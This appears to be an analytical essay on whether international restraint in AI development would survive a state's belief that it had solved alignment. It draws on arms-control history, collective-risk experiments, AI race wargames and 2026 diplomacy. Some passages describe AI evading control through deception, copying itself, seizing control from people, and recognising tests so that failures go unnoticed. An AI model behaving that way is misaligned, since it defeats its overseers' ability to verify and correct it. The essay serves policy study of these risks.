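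In Price and Tannenwald's account, the stigma against gas owed much to accident. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas warfare departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated what gas could do to win tariffs and keep their budgets. The campaign frightened the public into wanting a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete prohibition. That treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Price and Tannenwald also note that gas was the easiest of the new offensive weapons to defend against. Masks had already brought much of the danger under control by the time governments outlawed it.

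A stigma against a weapon should survive after its dangers become controllable if people object to the weapon itself and not just to one of its effects. That may be why gas and nuclear testing turned out so differently. People came to regard gas itself as illegitimate, but much of the protest against testing was about fallout, and it faded when the tests moved underground.

Changes in how people defended the use of gas are some evidence that the stigma is real. In 1915 Germany defended gas as no crueller than shells, and an American senator, David Reed, made a similar case during the debate on the Geneva Protocol. Italy in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1980s used gas without claiming that it was humane. The stigma did not stop either country from using it, however, and Price and Tannenwald think it was weaker in wars that Europeans regarded as outside the "civilised" world. The stigma took decades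 to form, and the gas casualties of a world war contributed to it.

### Monitoring and the temptation to cheat

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though they ought to prefer a deal to an expensive arms race, because inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also see enough to help plan an attack. In the 1930s Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because inspectors would have discovered how weak those forces were. The great powers could still limit battleships because spies could watch them being built.

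In their model, one state promises not to arm and a rival rewards it for keeping the promise. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where

- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period;
- τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the most the rival can offer as a reward, which the cheat loses when discovered;
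- G is what successful arming is worth, compared with being caught and punished;
- k is the cost of the attempt.

Coe and Vaynman's model extends easily to weapons that endanger their owners, a case the paper does not discuss. A state that becomes able to use such a weapon safely has more to gain from it, so G rises. If nothing else changes, τ has to rise too, which means closer monitoring just when the state has a new secret to protect.

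This theory explains the failure of the germ weapons ban better than the other theories do, because the ban had almost no monitoring when Soviet leaders came to value the weapons. It also fits the test ban, which covered explosions that other countries could detect from outside and left out those that would have required inspectors to verify.

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty does not fit Coe and Vaynman's model. They show that if monitoring revealed no military secrets, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat, because cheating would bring an immediate response and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Satellites could monitor missile defences reasonably well, yet the United States openly withdrew. The model has only two players, so it leaves out the other countries that worried American leaders.

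Their deals also depend on compensating the state that could arm. A state that gained control over a dangerous weapon would therefore expect a better offer in return for restraint. The nearest example in the table is Gorbachev's offer over SDI at Reykjavik, which Reagan turned down.

### Few cases and several causes

Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not a fair sample. Historians know about them because governments negotiated in public, fought wars or were caught. If a state secretly broke a ban and was never discovered, historians would count the ban as a success for restraint. They would also miss any weapon so dangerous that nobody tried to build it, because there would be no treaty to study.

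Other things were usually changing when the danger became controllable. The chemical weapons ban followed the end of the Cold War as well as the invention of safer shells. A single treaty may also have had several purposes. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration negotiated the ABM Treaty to reduce arms, to make war less likely and to gain an advantage, so its later collapse cannot be attributed to the failure of any one of these aims. Changes of leadership matter too. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political upheaval inside a country can open the way to arms control. This might help to explain the agreements of the late 1980s and early 1990s without reference to technology.

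None of the dangers in the table is comparable in scale to losing control of a superintelligence, except perhaps nuclear war, which would require somebody to decide to attack. The difference in scale could make governments more careful than they were about gas or fallout, but it also removes the chance to learn from a mistake, which they had in every earlier case. Governments still had nine years to negotiate a test ban after the designers of Castle Bravo misjudged their bomb, whereas a government that was equally wrong about a superintelligence might be unable to negotiate anything afterwards.

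## Experiments on cooperation under a shared threat

Researchers can repeatedly stage a small disaster in a laboratory, which they can't do with historical events. The experiments most relevant to AI restraint are games in which a group must pay to avert a joint loss, surveys about using nuclear weapons, and role-played races to build advanced AI.

### When disaster becomes less likely

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues gave €40 to each student in 30 groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into the group's common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 per student, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the group, of losing what they had left.

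| Risk of losing everything if the group falls short | Kept by a student who pays €20 and whose group succeeds | Expected by a student who pays nothing and whose group fails | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, refusing to pay was sensible, and no group reached the target. When the risk was 90 per cent, everyone would have gained from success, but half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly. The larger risk therefore made cooperation much more likely but did not guarantee it.

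All the students in a group faced the same probability and knew it. The game therefore resembles a world in which AI becomes safer for everyone, and it doesn't cover the case where only one state thinks the danger is over.

Fear can also make people do more than their interests require. In *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) describe a version of the game in which the size of the possible loss did not affect the cost of preventing it. They told the players this, but those who faced a larger loss still guessed that prevention would cost more, and they overpaid. If governments think the same way, a state that comes to see misalignment as a smaller threat may also assume that preventing it takes less effort, and cut its precautions further than the evidence justifies.

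### Not knowing where the danger begins

People may be unsure how bad a disaster would be or what would set it off. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested each kind of uncertainty separately on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten.

Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but everyone lost €15 if the group contributed too few. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

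When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips to avert the disaster, eight groups out of ten succeeded. All ten succeeded when they knew this threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. These groups contributed 77 chips on average, about half as many as groups that knew the threshold. Only one of the ten had any chance of averting the disaster, and that chance was 7 per cent. Groups that knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss did about as badly. Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others, then mostly gave less than they had pledged.

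Cooperation collapses when the target is uncertain because one student's contribution then does little to prevent disaster. If the group is exactly on course for a known target of 150 chips, a student who gives nothing saves €6 but loses €15. If the target could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the student who buys the chip, who also gets a return of 5 cents, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. The students are therefore back in a prisoner's dilemma, although the disaster is as bad as before.

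In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty a group can tolerate by comparing five ranges centred on 150, with 100 students in each. They took the results for the narrowest and widest ranges from their earlier experiment.

| Chips needed | Average group contribution | Students who gave at least what they pledged | Outcome in ten groups |
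|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 98% | Eight averted disaster |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 80% | Four certain to avert it, six with a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 55% | None had any chance |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 46% | None had any chance |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 18% | One had a 7% chance |

Their theory says that mutual restraint is stable only while the range is no wider than

X / (c − b),

where X is the loss from disaster, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is the return on it. With a loss of €15, the limit is 15.8 chips. Cooperation duly broke down somewhere between a range of 10 and a range of 20.

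People can cooperate under more uncertainty about the threshold when they have more to lose. If the students had stood to lose €150, the formula would have allowed a range of 158 chips, enough to cover even the widest range in the experiment. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, which seems to put AI at the bottom of this table, but governments that truly expected extinction might cooperate anyway. A state that believed it had solved alignment would expect to lose almost nothing, and then almost no range would be narrow enough for it to cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later paper on similar games, reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

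In each of the two groups that failed when the threshold was known, a single student gave far less than he or she had pledged, and nobody else could respond in time. No student in these games was immune to the disaster, but an immune one would have given nothing, because even a cheap chip costs 10 cents and returns 5. With enough warning, the other nine could have saved themselves by giving 16 or 17 chips each instead of 15. Rivals in AI could not make up the shortfall this way, because one state's extra caution does not make another's system any safer.

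### Adding a technical fix

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Many experts fear that the prospect of it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They usually call this moral hazard, and it is the same reaction as risk compensation. An alignment technique might weaken an AI agreement in a similar way, so experiments on geoengineering come closest to testing whether people keep up their restraint once they expect to be able to control the danger.

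Andrews, Delton and Kline published one such game in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). They recruited players online and put them in groups of five. Four were citizens, who each had 100 tokens worth a cent apiece and would lose everything unless they jointly paid 160 tokens. The fifth was a policymaker with 60 tokens at stake. The policymaker could not pay towards the target but could deploy a technical fix at no cost. The fix had a 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent chance of ending the danger completely, and did no harm if it failed. The policymaker knew the exact chance. The citizens knew the five possible values and whether the policymaker had used the fix.

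Citizens paid the same amount whether or not the policymaker used the fix, but policymakers expected otherwise. Ninety-nine per cent of policymakers used the fix when it was most likely to work, but only 39 per cent did when it was least likely to, although using it could only help. Those who didn't use it seem to have feared that citizens would stop paying and rely on a fix that would probably fail.

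Andrews and colleagues ran a second experiment to make moral hazard more likely to appear. This time, some citizens did not know the possible odds that the fix would work, so they could imagine that it was nearly certain to. A control group never heard of a fix. Citizens paid around 50 tokens in every condition, and only slightly less when the researchers had mentioned the fix.

This null result is real, but it covers only a fix that citizens had reason to doubt. A citizen who paid 40 tokens as part of a successful group kept 60. One who paid nothing and relied on the fix could expect more than 60 only if the fix had a better than 60 per cent chance of success. The five possible chances averaged 50 per cent, so continuing to pay was usually the better choice. A government convinced that it has solved alignment would put its chance of success well above 60 per cent, and Milinski's results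 at low risk are probably a better guide to that case.

The policymakers' mistake may have a parallel in AI. A government with a partial solution to alignment might keep it secret for fear that its rival would respond by speeding up. In the game, this sort of fear deprived everyone of a free chance of safety. But rivals in an AI race might actually speed up, because they want to win. The citizens in the game were not trying to beat one another and could gain only the tokens they kept. That difference may be why Stafford and colleagues' model of rivals produces risk compensation and this experiment did not.

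In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) gave players a fix that could hurt other people. 120 American students played 15 rounds in groups of three that changed after every round. In each round, a student could invest up to 100 units in reducing a shared loss. From the sixth round on, some students could also deploy geoengineering after seeing how much their group had invested. Geoengineering was free but only partly effective, and the highest level any member chose applied to all three. Members preferred different levels, and both too much and too little caused losses.

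In the first five rounds, when the rules were identical, average investment was about 48 units in both sets of groups. In the remaining rounds it was 33 without the fix and 41 with it. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players invested more to reduce the need for the fix, and so limit the damage from somebody else's use of it. But the new rule may have revived cooperation simply by interrupting play, which it did in only one set of groups. Contributions in such games usually decline from round to round and often recover after an interruption.

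Despite the extra cooperation, groups used about 25 per cent more geoengineering than was best for them overall, and in four cases out of five the member who wanted the most set the level. This game was closer to one-sided control than the others, because one player could act alone and impose the result on the rest. A state without a solution to alignment might likewise offer more restraint in the hope that a confident rival would wait, but if states behaved like these students, the rival would often go ahead anyway.

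Evidence from outside the laboratory also points to little moral hazard among the public. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation* reports an experiment on Facebook that reached about 340,000 people. Messages about solar geoengineering or removing carbon from the air mostly didn't change people's willingness to support a large American environmental charity. The exceptions involved extreme messengers or extreme wording. Earlier surveys reviewed by Andrews and colleagues mostly had similar results. In one, respondents disliked geoengineering so much that they would pay to prevent its use.

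These participants had much less at stake than people negotiating for a country. A student who misjudges a game goes home with perhaps €15 less, and a person scrolling through Facebook loses nothing. Governments face a choice with the same structure as the students' choice, if the game describes it correctly. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which way a change in the danger pushes people than of how far it would push a government.

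### Would people use nuclear weapons if they worked better?

Some survey experiments nearly separate moral objection from fear of retaliation, because they describe an enemy that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria, and to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on it. The researchers told every respondent that the nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, but varied the conventional strike's chance between 90, 70 and 45 per cent. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally effective, rising to about half when the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed.

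If people objected to nuclear weapons on principle, the odds of success should have made little difference. Most respondents avoided nuclear weapons when they offered no advantage, which suggests some aversion, although worry about setting a precedent could also explain this. Either way, respondents were willing to set their reluctance aside for a large enough military benefit.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) varied the number of civilians a strike would kill. In their scenario, the United States was at war with Iran and could either continue a ground invasion, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent still preferred it when it would kill two million. When conventional bombs would kill the same 100,000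 people, about two-thirds preferred to bomb.

A twentyfold difference in foreign deaths changed support by only eight points. If these answers are a guide, harm to bystanders was not restraining the American public very much, which weakens the argument that low-yield weapons would be easier to use because they kill fewer bystanders. But the people at risk were on the enemy's side, so the experiment can't show how respondents would have reacted to fallout drifting over American troops or an ally, which is closer to a shared danger.

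Officials may be more cautious than the public. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined the records of 26 wargames that members of the American strategic elite played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. Unlike survey respondents, they acted in front of colleagues and had to follow a crisis through to its consequences. Leaders in a real crisis would feel even more responsible for the outcome, so polls probably understate their reluctance. Polls are better evidence of whether voters would punish a president for using nuclear weapons.

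By 2013 nuclear weapons had carried a stigma for more than half a century, yet respondents in the surveys still set it aside when the weapons offered a large enough advantage. States that agreed not to build superintelligence would have a much weaker taboo to rely on, because many people would regard a safe superintelligence as a triumph.

### Forty-three imaginary AI races

Role-playing exercises about AI let the players bargain, spy and cheat. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, split into four teams that usually represented the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. In each turn the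 teams chose policies and divided up their research effort, in secret if they wished, and a facilitator decided what happened. The aim was "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The teams usually raced, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact count. In most games the two governments competed through companies they supported, and in a large minority they competed directly. Companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but neglected it in their own research until the final stages.

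Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party privately whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the parties had put more work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat.

No team that was ready to deploy held back because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some teams paused earlier, before reaching the most advanced systems, and those games often ended better. Similarly, in the repeated version of the RAND game, restraint is easier to sustain while the prize is still distant.

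At least some of these players still feared the technology. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. So they probably deployed it despite the danger, as states do in Tan's model, without first having to persuade themselves that the danger had gone.

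Under the rules, no team could confirm that its own system was safe before deploying it, and a dice roll generally decided this at the end. Several teams often reached the technology in the final turn. Each then rolled separately, and one unsafe system spoiled the outcome for everybody. If three teams each had a 90 per cent chance of success, for example, the chance that all three systems were safe would be 73 per cent. Tan's model does not include this possibility.

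Players came closest to solving alignment in games where one side put great effort into safety. Players representing China often did so, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that when China won the race, the risk of misalignment was often as low as the players could make it. This did not reassure the other side, and the researchers frequently saw careful safety work come to nothing because the trailing state started a conflict to stop its rival from permanently imposing its values. In quite a few games the trailing state attacked the leader with cyber weapons or armed force, and in a few someone used nuclear weapons.

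Several features of these games make them unreliable as forecasts. The designers wanted to teach people about the dangers of AI and deliberately made progress fast. The evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators who also helped to invent the game and judged its events, and they filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the players, including those representing the Chinese government, were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. The game also stops soon after somebody deploys, so a player who gambles doesn't have to live with the result. A government would expect to go on governing, which ought to make it more careful than a team in its last turn.

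The facilitators concluded that good outcomes often depend on an agreement that lets every state keep its independence and values, whoever builds the AI first. To stop the winner from breaking that agreement, they said, the rivals would have to build safeguards into the systems together and inspect each other's work, which would take more cooperation on secret military technology than states have ever managed.

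## How governments and AI companies treat misalignment risk today

The American and Chinese governments, which players in those games usually represented, held several rounds of talks about AI in 2026. They agreed to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions, but neither promised to slow AI development. The clearest official measure to slow anyone's progress is the American limit on selling advanced chips to China, which is meant to keep the United States ahead.

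### Washington's view of the danger

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on their most powerful AI models. The order listed the ability to evade human control through deception among the dangers. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

President Trump's main AI strategy, *Winning the Race* (2025), concentrates on removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American AI. It also recommends research into how advanced systems work and how to control them, but its stated concern is reliability, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They add that staff cuts in early 2025 dismissed most of the federal employees who worked on AI, including those who worked on its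 safety.

In September 2026, Trump called fears about AI a hoax and then told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Hours before he met Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice).

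His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the talks with China and worries mostly about losing the AI race. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In the RAND game's terms, Bessent is describing an enormous gap between coming first and coming second, and he gives little weight to the shared cost.

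In that game, a government that never took the danger seriously has the same incentives as one that believes its engineers have removed it. To that extent, part of the American government already behaves like the confident country, although nobody has solved alignment.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes US officials meeting their Chinese counterparts to discuss AI guardrails while Trump publicly rejected the idea. Fear of catastrophe had helped to put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). China's official summary of the summit says Trump told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity". That is Beijing's account of a private conversation, and the White House had not published its own by the next morning.

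Some Americans accept that misalignment is dangerous and conclude that their country should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States pause near the end of the race to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan depends on China not attacking in the meantime and on the US government actually giving up part of its lead for safety, which they doubt the present government would do.

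### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not talk or act, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach it first. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that treat AI as a contest.

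Chinese policy documents offer some support. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely the country uses AI, rising to 90 per cent by 2030 on its chosen measure, but sets no date for AGI.

The contrary view has official backing in the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a report that counts against their own argument, Jared Perlo's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (NBC News, 2025). In September 2025 Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, publicly described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

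Rendall and colleagues have the better evidence on declared state policy, because the counterexample is the ambition of one executive, who does not speak for a state. But declared policy is a poor guide to secret intentions, as when the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme while negotiating a ban on such weapons.

Even if China is holding back, the reason may be a shortage of chips rather than fear of misalignment. The two would look much the same from outside. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

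Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, because it had loosened its limits on chip exports to China when they wrote in October. That evidence is now weaker because the US Commerce Department tightened the limits again on 16 November. The new rules cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

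American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced new channels for consultation but no breakthrough. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang calls the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the meeting had given talks on AI a more practical framework.

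The September summit in Washington went further. A White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, so the title does not mean the governments are discussing systems that far exceed human ability. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what either side would have to reveal.

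On 10 November, Bessent said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of these aims, comparing tests is the most relevant to misalignment, since each government could learn how the other decides that a model is safe. Rendall and colleagues also favour sharing solutions to alignment. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

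Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was winning. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. If Chinese officials also believe this about Washington, they may see an American warning about misalignment as a trick to slow China down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He insisted that this had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government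 has explained how the understanding will work.

Both leaders give up little by making this promise, since neither is known to want machines to start a war without him. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that automating launch decisions might appeal to weaker nuclear states when they are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

### Several meanings of "control"

China's summary of the September summit quotes Xi saying that "AI must be kept under human control". An American reader might take this as a warning about misaligned superintelligence, and some Chinese documents do warn of this. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, says that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second version, from September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one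 of its principles.

But the second version also applies the phrase to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that AI could put in the wrong hands. That is misuse, which can happen even when a system follows its instructions. "Controllable" also has another meaning in Chinese policy. When Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China needed "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software, he meant technology that foreign governments could not cut off.

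American officials are also vague about human control. Bessent speaks of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", which could describe a general approving a strike or an engineer switching off a rogue model. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, talks about human control over "the decision to kill".

Two governments could sign a promise to keep AI under human control and later disagree about whether they had achieved it. A state that mainly wanted to stop its models from helping terrorists might announce success once the safeguards against this worked. A rival worried about misalignment would think the first state had stopped being careful before solving the problem.

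### The Paris Call

The most explicit text on misalignment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came from a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. It names "model misalignment, including loss of control" as a risk, alongside misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Accounts of who signed differ because the list grew. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

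The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent still took part in the meeting. Without the two leading powers, the Paris Call cannot restrain the race that most worries its supporters, although it places at least a moral obligation on some of the companies competing in that race.

Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use matters because a misaligned system could cause harm before release. Developers also promise to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies are to share warnings about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

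Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is weak, and the text supports this view. It contains no common limit on risk, no deadline, no stated consequences for companies that break their commitments, and no call to slow AI development. Its stated ambition is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". The Dutch version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version, from the day before, has the same passage without verification, which suggests that somebody wanted a stronger declaration.

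### A UN framework within a year

Two weeks later Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He spoke at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

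Other participants at the summit wanted AI capacity as well as safety. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, reported support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The summit's closing statement also urged governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of processors that poorer countries could share. Governments with little AI of their own may see a freeze as a way to keep them behind, much as d'Estournelles de Constant thought in 1907 that a ban on bombing from the air would deprive small countries of a cheap defence.

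Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the world needed "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and shared methods to verify risks. The threats he described there included AI that selects targets in war, AI connected to nuclear command systems, and the spread of falsehoods, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). All three can arise even when AI systems do what their owners ask.

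Guterres's plan faces an obstacle, since Trump had told the General Assembly two months earlier that the United States would reject a global mechanism. A framework could still begin without the Americans, as the Ottawa landmine treaty did. But most countries that signed that treaty in 1997 were giving up mines they had or might have wanted, while few of the countries that might join Guterres's framework could build a superintelligence.

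### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Some heads of AI companies are more worried than their governments. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

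Commercial interest probably explains part of this split. A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, whereas a pause could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. The warnings may still be sincere, but they are weaker evidence of fear than one company stopping alone at its own expense would be.

A company that stops development alone falls behind its competitors. Companies that agree to stop together may break American antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Dario Amodei of Anthropic therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies don't need to wait for a waiver to work on safety.

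On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The allegation is not proof that the companies agreed on anything, or that any of them slowed down. But a lawyer could reasonably advise an executive to say less about slowing development. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

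The Brussels Times reports that Trump gathered top AI executives in September, and that they signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. Self-regulation lets each company decide when its own system is safe, so a company that believed it had solved alignment would not have to convince anyone else. Governments could require a slowdown themselves, since antitrust law only stops competitors from arranging one.

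### Which dangers the texts name

Misalignment appears by name in only one of the main texts and statements of autumn 2026.

| Text or statement | Dangers it names | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| **White House fact sheet, September** | Unspecified risks and "incidents" | Regular talks and a warning channel |
| **China's summit summary, September** | Misuse, abuse, AI outside human control | Continued talks |
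| **Paris Call, November** | Misuse, misalignment, loss of control, removal of safeguards | Testing, warnings, ways to shut models down |
| **Bessent on Shenzhen, November** | AI taking major military action by itself | A human in major military decisions |
| **Guterres at the Security Council, November** | AI in war and nuclear command, falsehoods | Common baselines, verification, oversight |

An agreement that names several dangers depends less on alignment staying unsolved. A state that trusted its own AI would still want a warning if its rival's AI escaped, and it would still fear misuse, as in Root's model. The analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describe AI as a risk shared by the United States and China.

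Different dangers call for different rules. Governments can reduce misuse by making companies secure their models and refuse dangerous requests, and neither measure requires anyone to build more slowly. Only fear of the system itself, or of what a rival would do with it, gives a state much reason to want a limit on development. If a future agreement included such a limit and one party claimed to have solved alignment, the agreement might narrow rather than collapse. The parties could keep the rules on misuse and drop the limit, much as nuclear powers agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere but continued testing underground.

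The Shenzhen understanding might be vulnerable in another way. One reason to keep a human in a military decision is that the machine may misread its orders or pursue the wrong goal. A general who was certain his AI was aligned might see the human as a delay, especially if he thought the enemy had already removed humans from its own decisions.

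## Could a state know that alignment was solved for itself?

A general who was certain his AI was aligned would be relying on what engineers had told him. If they or their government say that alignment is solved, they might be making any of four claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Our present systems behave well** | A long record in real use, and tests that a system cannot tell from real use | Systems that recognise tests, failures nobody notices |
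| **Our method will hold for far stronger systems** | An explanation of why it works, and correct predictions about each new generation | Nobody can test a superintelligence before building one |
| **Only we have the method** | Good intelligence on every rival laboratory | Secret research, leaks, independent discovery |
| **The system obeys us, and not merely its builders** | Government access to training, instructions and updates | The builders know far more about the system |

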